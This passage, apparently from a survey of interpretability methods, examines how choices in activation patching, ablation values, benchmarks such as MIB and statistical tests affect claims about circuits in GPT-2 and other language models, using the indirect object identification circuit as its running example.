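Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit again, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use values from another corrupted prompt instead of averages | Lower, but the difference is statistically significant only for heads |
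| Replace components at every position | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher with every increase |
| Use prompts where the answer is the second name, not the first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result for edges is the most worrying, because replacing edges at specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. The scores may be high because the test also cuts connections that normally lower the logit difference, such as some of those into the negative name movers. Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

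Averaging over more prompts gives the circuit higher scores. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per sentence template. An average over so few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which may distort the circuit's output. That would explain the difference in scores, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Averaging the logit differences before dividing can give a very different score from averaging each prompt's percentage, because the full network's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. But the separate percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied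 so much between prompts that the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual examples.

The choices can also change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small compiled model that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its attention heads uses the input only for token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the value of the edge from the input to this head with its value from another prompt doesn't affect the head, and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Setting the value to zero erases the positions, so the circuit must include the edge under that test.

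The 2023 study that introduced ACDC included the edge in the correct circuit, but the three search algorithms it compared all used values from other prompts or approximated doing so. The algorithms therefore seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues had all three replace edges and graded them against the circuit that this type of replacement requires, each recovered it perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the output of automated searches also depends on the threshold, metric and data, yet researchers usually report one fixed circuit.

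### What each replacement value leaves in place

Replacement values differ in how much they reveal about the original prompt, and in whether they add false information.

| Replacement | What it leaves in place | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even what is the same on every prompt | The network may never produce zero there |
| Noise added to the original value | Part of the information about the prompt | Unusual activations |
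| Average over a set of prompts | What those prompts have in common | The average may match no real input |
| Value from a random prompt (resample ablation) | What the prompts have in common | False details from the other prompt |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | Everything the two prompts share, such as the sentence template | False details where they differ |
| Optimal constant | Nothing specific to the prompt | The network may never produce this value |

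Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations outside the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name at all. They recommend using averages if the circuit only has to choose the right name once the context calls for one, because averages preserve that context.

The optimal constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They divide the damage from a replacement into deletion, which is the loss of information that the network needed, and spoofing, which is harm from misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or put it into a state that no training input produced. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a component with the constant

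$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. They find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the average.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement has an expected loss that is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest loss in it. Any loss beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no information about the prompt either.

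Suppose a component's value is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The next table gives the average squared error after each replacement for two networks that use the component differently.

| Network's output | Zero or average | Random prompt | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's value | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The square of its value | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first network needs the component's value, so deleting it raises the loss by at least 1. Replacing it with values from random prompts raises the loss by twice as much because half of those values have the wrong sign. The second network always outputs 1 and needs no information from the component, but replacing the component's value with its average, 0, still changes the output to 0.

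On the IOI task, Li and Janson compared the loss from optimal ablation with the loss from other methods for each head and MLP. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as using zeros, 33% as much as using averages and 18% as much as using random prompts. Their argument implies that spoofing caused most of the damage in those three tests. Optimal ablation caused 89% as much loss as using matched corrupted prompts, so well-chosen prompt pairs avoid much of the problem.

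Optimal ablation also gave a much lower loss for whole circuits. In separate searches for the best IOI circuit under each replacement method, the 1,000-edge circuit found with optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the one found with matched prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random prompts.

Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the hand-made IOI circuit and automatically found ones. Under the other methods, an automatic circuit with fewer edges had a loss 84% to 85% lower than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best automatic circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made one by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because people built the hand-made circuit from a detailed understanding of the network.

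That argument assumes the hand-made circuit is nearly right. A low loss is also weaker evidence when the constants were trained to improve the circuit's performance. The constants could put the network into a state it never reaches naturally, and the circuit might then work through one of the hidden pathways described in the previous section.

### Why group effects are not sums of single effects

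A faithfulness test replaces many components together, while most searches for circuits score them one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of replacing a group $C$ is

$$\text{effect}(C) = \sum_{m \in C} \text{effect}(m) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{interaction}(T).$$

The second sum has one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For two components, the interaction is the effect of replacing both minus the sum of the effects of replacing each alone. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million of these terms, and measuring heads individually doesn't reveal any of them.

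Here, the interaction is one component's effect after the other has been replaced, minus its effect before. This equals the joint effect minus the two separate effects. If the output needs both components, replacing either or both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either component is enough, replacing one has no effect and replacing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1. These signs are the reverse of those for a component and its bypass.

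The formula also works when the two components are groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, with the IOI circuit's heads as one group and the rest of the model's heads as the other. They used 1,000 prompt pairs and replaced heads at every position with their values from a three-name prompt.

| Heads replaced | Number of heads | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
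| Those outside the circuit | 118 | 1.44 |
| The circuit | 26 | 4.75 |
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The interaction between the two groups is

$$3.68 - 4.75 - 1.44 = -2.51,$$

or −2.52 before rounding. When the circuit is intact, the outside heads add 1.44 to the logit difference. Once the circuit is corrupted, corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been pushing the network toward the wrong name.

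A faithfulness score therefore doesn't measure the circuit's share of the behaviour. If the full effect is the drop from replacing all heads, the circuit by itself preserves (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61% of it, but replacing the circuit removes 4.75 / 3.68 = 129%. These percentages would be equal if there were no interaction. They differ by 68 points, which is the size of the interaction divided by the full effect.

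The drop of 1.44 is also about three times the drop that gave Wang and colleagues their 87% score, although the circuit has the same heads in both experiments. Wang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, and kept each head only at the positions where the circuit needs it. The newer experiment used activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and that change lowered the score in Miller and colleagues' tests.

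All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects the repetition have negative interactions, as expected if they pass a signal along a chain, because disabling one head leaves less for disabling the other to change. Some of the backup heads show the opposite pattern. Head 10.2 raises the logit difference by 0.05 when the name movers work and by 0.31 when they don't, while head 11.2 lowers it by 0.36 when they work and raises it by 0.24 when they don't.

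In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use freezing to stop such compensation from distorting a search. When they replaced each group of IOI heads in the usual way, the backup name movers had a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). They then froze randomly chosen downstream components at their clean values and averaged the results. This time the name movers had the larger effect (1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups).

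The search method JuntaLearner looks for sets of heads that have large effects when replaced together. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. Replacing large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and shrinking the sets helps separate the heads that matter from the rest.

### MIB

With so many choices to make, researchers can't easily tell whether one search method is better than another or was only tested differently. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that fixes most of these choices. Its circuit track covers four types of task: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

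Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner that supplies the replacement values, so all methods face the same test. The final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names that don't appear in the public data. For a circuit $C$ in network $N$, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. Unlike the percentage that Wang and colleagues used, this score is zero when the circuit does no better than no circuit at all.

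Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's edges, or a ranking from which to build them. The benchmark combines the resulting scores in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

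If a method's circuits scored 1 at every size, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD 0. If they scored 1.5 at every size, its CPR would improve to 1.5, but its CMD would worsen to 0.5. CPR is therefore useful for finding components that help with a task, while CMD is useful for explaining what the network does, including its mistakes.

Mueller and colleagues found that the methods that did best on circuits were attribution methods, which estimate effects from gradients, and mask optimization, which learns which edges to keep. A second track tests whether methods can locate a high-level variable inside a network. DAS did best there. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to describe each activation with a few active features, and those features did no better than ordinary neurons.

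The benchmark's baselines also show the effect of the replacement value. One baseline, edge attribution patching (EAP), applies attribution patching to edges. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03 when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit, but 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. The final test always uses counterfactual values, so the difference may come partly from using the same kind of value in the search and the test. It doesn't show that counterfactual values find better circuits in general.

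Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to a 2025 competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private test set. The next table compares two of the submissions with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

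| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Filtering out edges with inconsistent effects | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

Averaging several methods gave the best CPR in all three settings. The filtering method drops edges whose estimated effects change sign between samples of the data, and selects edges more carefully than by taking the top of a ranking. It had the best CMD on IOI, but did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best, because the best method depended on the metric.

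On the variable track, one team beat DAS by adding nonlinear functions to it. In Llama-3.1, average accuracy for the variable that records a city's continent rose from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues want further checks before accepting such gains, because flexible functions can find variables that the network doesn't use. Both tracks stayed open to new submissions after the competition.

Several methods from 2026 improve on earlier circuit baselines. The five-step version of Zhang and Wang's second-order correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both metrics in five of six settings on the public test set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two.

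In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the official circuit leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. This is presumably a CPR, since a CMD that high would be very poor. A CPR of 5.6 would mean that the circuits preferred the right answer much more strongly than the full network did. The circuits may therefore be useful for identifying edges that support the right answer, but reproduce the network's behavior poorly.

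A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* used the public test set to compare JuntaLearner with the circuits that the *Matryoshka* team released. JuntaLearner did better on CMD and on two new measures. The first, kill, is the effect of replacing the circuit divided by the effect of replacing all the candidate components. The IOI circuit's 129% above is a kill score of 1.29. The second, net, is the kill score, capped at 1, minus the average damage that replacing the circuit does to other tasks. Without this subtraction, a circuit could score well by including heads that the network needs for almost everything.

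*Slaying the Hydra* also criticizes CPR and CMD for giving small circuits too little weight. Both give the step from 1% to 2% of the network no more weight than the step from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. In an example from Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovers subject-verb agreement with a small circuit, while another needs a larger circuit and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both score the second ranking as better. Measuring circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives early recovery more weight, reverses the order.

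## How much a passed test shows

When an intervention gives the predicted result, researchers may take it as support for any of four claims:

- the component matters, so changing it changes the behaviour;
- the circuit suffices, so the behaviour survives without the rest of the network;
- the circuit is complete, so it includes everything the network uses to produce the behaviour;
- the high-level model is the right description, so its variables and steps are the ones the network computes.

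Most common tests address only whether components matter and whether circuits suffice.

### Sufficient but incomplete circuits

Suppose five identical components, A to E, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the network outputs the majority value. Someone proposes A, B and C as the circuit.

| Components the researcher corrupts | Components still clean | Output |
|---|---|---|
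| D, E (everything outside the circuit) | A, B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C (the circuit) | D, E | 0 |
| A | B, C, D, E | 1 |
| A, D, E | B, C | 0 |

The circuit passes the two usual tests. The behaviour survives when only the circuit is clean and disappears when only the circuit is corrupted. But the circuit omits D and E, which do the same job as A, B and C. Corrupting A reveals the omission, because the full network still outputs 1 while the circuit alone outputs 0. A search that corrupts one component at a time would miss all five, since no single corruption has an effect.

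Wang and colleagues define completeness by this kind of comparison. They remove a subset $K$ of the circuit's components from both the circuit $C$ and the network $M$, and compare the average logit differences, $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit is complete, this score is small for every $K$. The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores, but a search for high-scoring subsets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal logit difference.

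Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but even tests on random subsets of its heads showed that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a general reason why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. To be fully faithful, a circuit has to include both inputs of an AND or a sum, but only one input of an OR. Adding the OR's other input doesn't make the circuit more faithful, so a search for faithful circuits can miss it.

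### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such requirements into statistical tests. Three strict tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is good:

- Equivalence: the circuit outscores the full network on about half of the examples, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full network's scores.
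- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons.

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues made them by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled with Tracr, where the correct circuit is known. The induction circuit and a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation came from small trained transformers, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

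| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass here means only that the test did not reject the null hypothesis, which can happen because there were too few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of each difference. A circuit fails if it always scores 0.01 below the network, but passes if it scores 3 higher on half of the examples and 3 lower on the rest.

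Two other tests are more lenient, but a circuit passes only if it beats random circuits at least 90% of the time. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, and the other two trained circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of it. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

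These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but they contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without making either less faithful.

### Certifying a score

Researchers often watch a score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals that remain valid however often a researcher checks them. They bound the average score

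$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim \Pi}[Y(x, i)],$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is a distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, such as whether two outputs agree. With 95% confidence, every interval in the sequence contains $\theta$, so the researcher can stop at any time.

The more efficient of his two constructions uses imaginary bets. For each possible average $m$, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The method rules out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

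Asiaee first tested networks that classify handwritten digits. One simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. For each test, he drew two images, swapped each of the 256 units between their runs with probability $p$, and checked whether the original and simplified networks gave the same answer.

| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Tests needed to certify at least 90% |
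|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | Not certified |

The networks are the same in both rows. A certificate for $p = 0.1$ therefore does not support a claim about $p = 0.5$, where about 128 units change at once instead of about 26. Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on suspected failures if they reweight the results to match the original distribution. This helps find counterexamples, but a certificate can then require more tests.

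A second experiment restored the clean values of the indirect object identification (IOI) heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small and measured what share of the logit difference this recovered.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify 90% | Tests to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

These numbers don't show that three heads are enough to do the task, because the name movers' clean outputs already include the results of upstream heads' computations. The same was true in the toy network, where restoring $c$ alone recovered 88%. The score is also capped at 100%, so it hides overshooting. Asiaee's method estimates a quantity reliably, but he distinguishes this from establishing that the quantity captures the network's causal structure.

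### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

A circuit can also pass tests of sufficiency and necessity without revealing much about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. Most of the same parts should recur across examples of the task (consistency), and removing the circuit should harm that task more than removing another task's circuit would (specificity).

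Researchers studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts on at least half of its lists. They then set circuits to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

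| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own, in percentage points | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

In each cell, the first number is for EAP-IG and the second is for relevance patching. The larger circuits recur reliably, and for most tasks removing them does more damage than removing random parts of the same kinds. But removing them damages other tasks almost as much as their own. The neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, though few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. IOI is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't lower IOI accuracy at all.

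Much of the overlap comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share an MLP while using different neurons inside it. Li and Subramani also consider that networks may reuse general-purpose components, in which case the overlap is a finding about the network, not a defect of the circuits. But components used in every task don't explain what distinguishes one task from another.

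The circuit found also depends on the search method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits shared only 23% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered these circuits more than changing the task did.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

The majority-vote network has ten possible circuits of three components, and they all pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for other cases like this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

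One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be labeled as logic gates in 536 ways that kept every step consistent with the network's activations. The study also started with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

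To see how two algorithms can differ, consider these ways of computing XOR from inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b), \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a).$$

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they describe different computations. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, so the counts don't apply to language models, but they show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score.

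Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar effect in GPT-2. After finding one IOI circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

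Even a circuit with three edges was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, and then to the output. Without any information from the prompt in its queries and keys, head 10.7 probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of "John" twice but that of "Mary" only once. That would produce the right answer by a shortcut, whereas in the full network this head makes the right answer less likely.

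Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task are active in normal operation, but their main tests show only that many subgraphs can do the task after everything else has been set to zero. Their requirement was lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above the other. When circuits found with another search method had to match the network's full output distribution, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits rose from 6% to 34%. A stricter test therefore removes some of the alternatives, but far from all.

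Different circuits can also be partial views of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialized. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

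Testing two circuits on each other's inputs is more informative than comparing their edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this test for circuits found on different variants of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit presented as an explanation of the task may therefore explain only one kind of prompt.

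### Uniqueness at a chosen level

One reply is that an explanation only has to be unique for a stated purpose or level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no single level is the mechanistic one, and that the right level depends on what researchers want to know. An account of which attention heads move a name and an account of the neurons involved can both be correct.

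In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The most detailed explanation is a full copy of the network, which has only one implementation. The least detailed gives only the inputs and outputs, so it fits every network with the same behaviour. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of detail chosen between these extremes.

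The method can compare two networks without describing either one's algorithm. It creates further implementations of a network's algorithm by changing parts of the network outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether the internal states of these versions resemble one another more than they resemble the other network's states. If they don't, the two networks get a score near 1.

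On a task with six known algorithms, pairs made up of one algorithm that sorts a list and one that counts its elements had an average score of 0.01. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the score also reflects broad similarity. On indirect object identification (IOI), pairs of networks within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.92 and pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.73, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the method needs a circuit to start from, and if that circuit is incomplete, changing the parts outside it could change the algorithm.

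Choosing a level removes only some of the conflicts. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the type of explanation, and still found incompatible explanations. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation is useful for prediction or control. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who wants the network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

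Whether the difference matters in practice depends on the goal. A smaller version of the majority-vote network will still work if it keeps A, B and C, or any other three components. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour can't rely on the same circuit, because they would wrongly conclude from it that removing A is enough.

Testing new predictions can help to choose between explanations. Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI depends on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. The rate was only 0.4% when the added sentence used the name that was already repeated, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The result counts against explanations that don't involve repetition, but many explanations that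 do involve it would predict the same result.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers state what has to be true for their causal conclusions to follow. They borrow the idea from economics, where researchers argue about causal claims by examining their stated assumptions. A paper would have to:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
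- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

The assumptions behind activation patching include that the circuit contains every relevant route, that the swap doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. For learned alignments, another assumption is that training found a real correspondence and not an artefact.

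In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three others did so in part. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again recorded no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so the full papers may contain one. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as partial disclosure.

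The audit is somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues. Lin and Liu criticize them for not stating the assumption that their circuit includes every causal route, but Wang and colleagues defined completeness, tested it and reported large failures in the original study. A numbered section would have made those failures easier to connect to the main claim.

Lin and Liu expect the objection that disclosure would become a formality, and they want reviewers to look for specific assumptions and possible counterevidence. For the interventions covered here, being specific means naming the choices behind each swap as well as the general assumptions. The next table does this for Asiaee's test of the three name movers.

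| What to disclose | The name mover test |
|---|---|
| Component and level of detail | The whole outputs of three attention heads |
| Upstream changes behind the new values | All of them, because the values come from a full clean run |
| Frozen and recomputed components | Nothing frozen, everything downstream recomputed |
| Direction | Clean values into a corrupted run |
| Inputs and interventions | IOI prompts, their corrupted partners, and the same three heads each time |
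| Score | Share of the logit difference recovered, limited to between 0 and 100%, then averaged |
| Claim | These heads' clean outputs are enough to restore most of the preference for the right name |
| Key assumption | The restored values don't activate a route that the network never normally uses |
| Result that would count against it | Recovery falls sharply when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges |

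Researchers testing a high-level model would also need to report the alignment, the kinds of maps they allow (because flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm), and the objective used to train those maps. For causal scrubbing, they would need to add which inputs they treat as interchangeable and whether irrelevant parts share a source input, since some false hypotheses pass under one sampling rule and fail under another. If they tried several circuits, sites or thresholds, they would also need to report how many, because the best of many scores tends to be too high.
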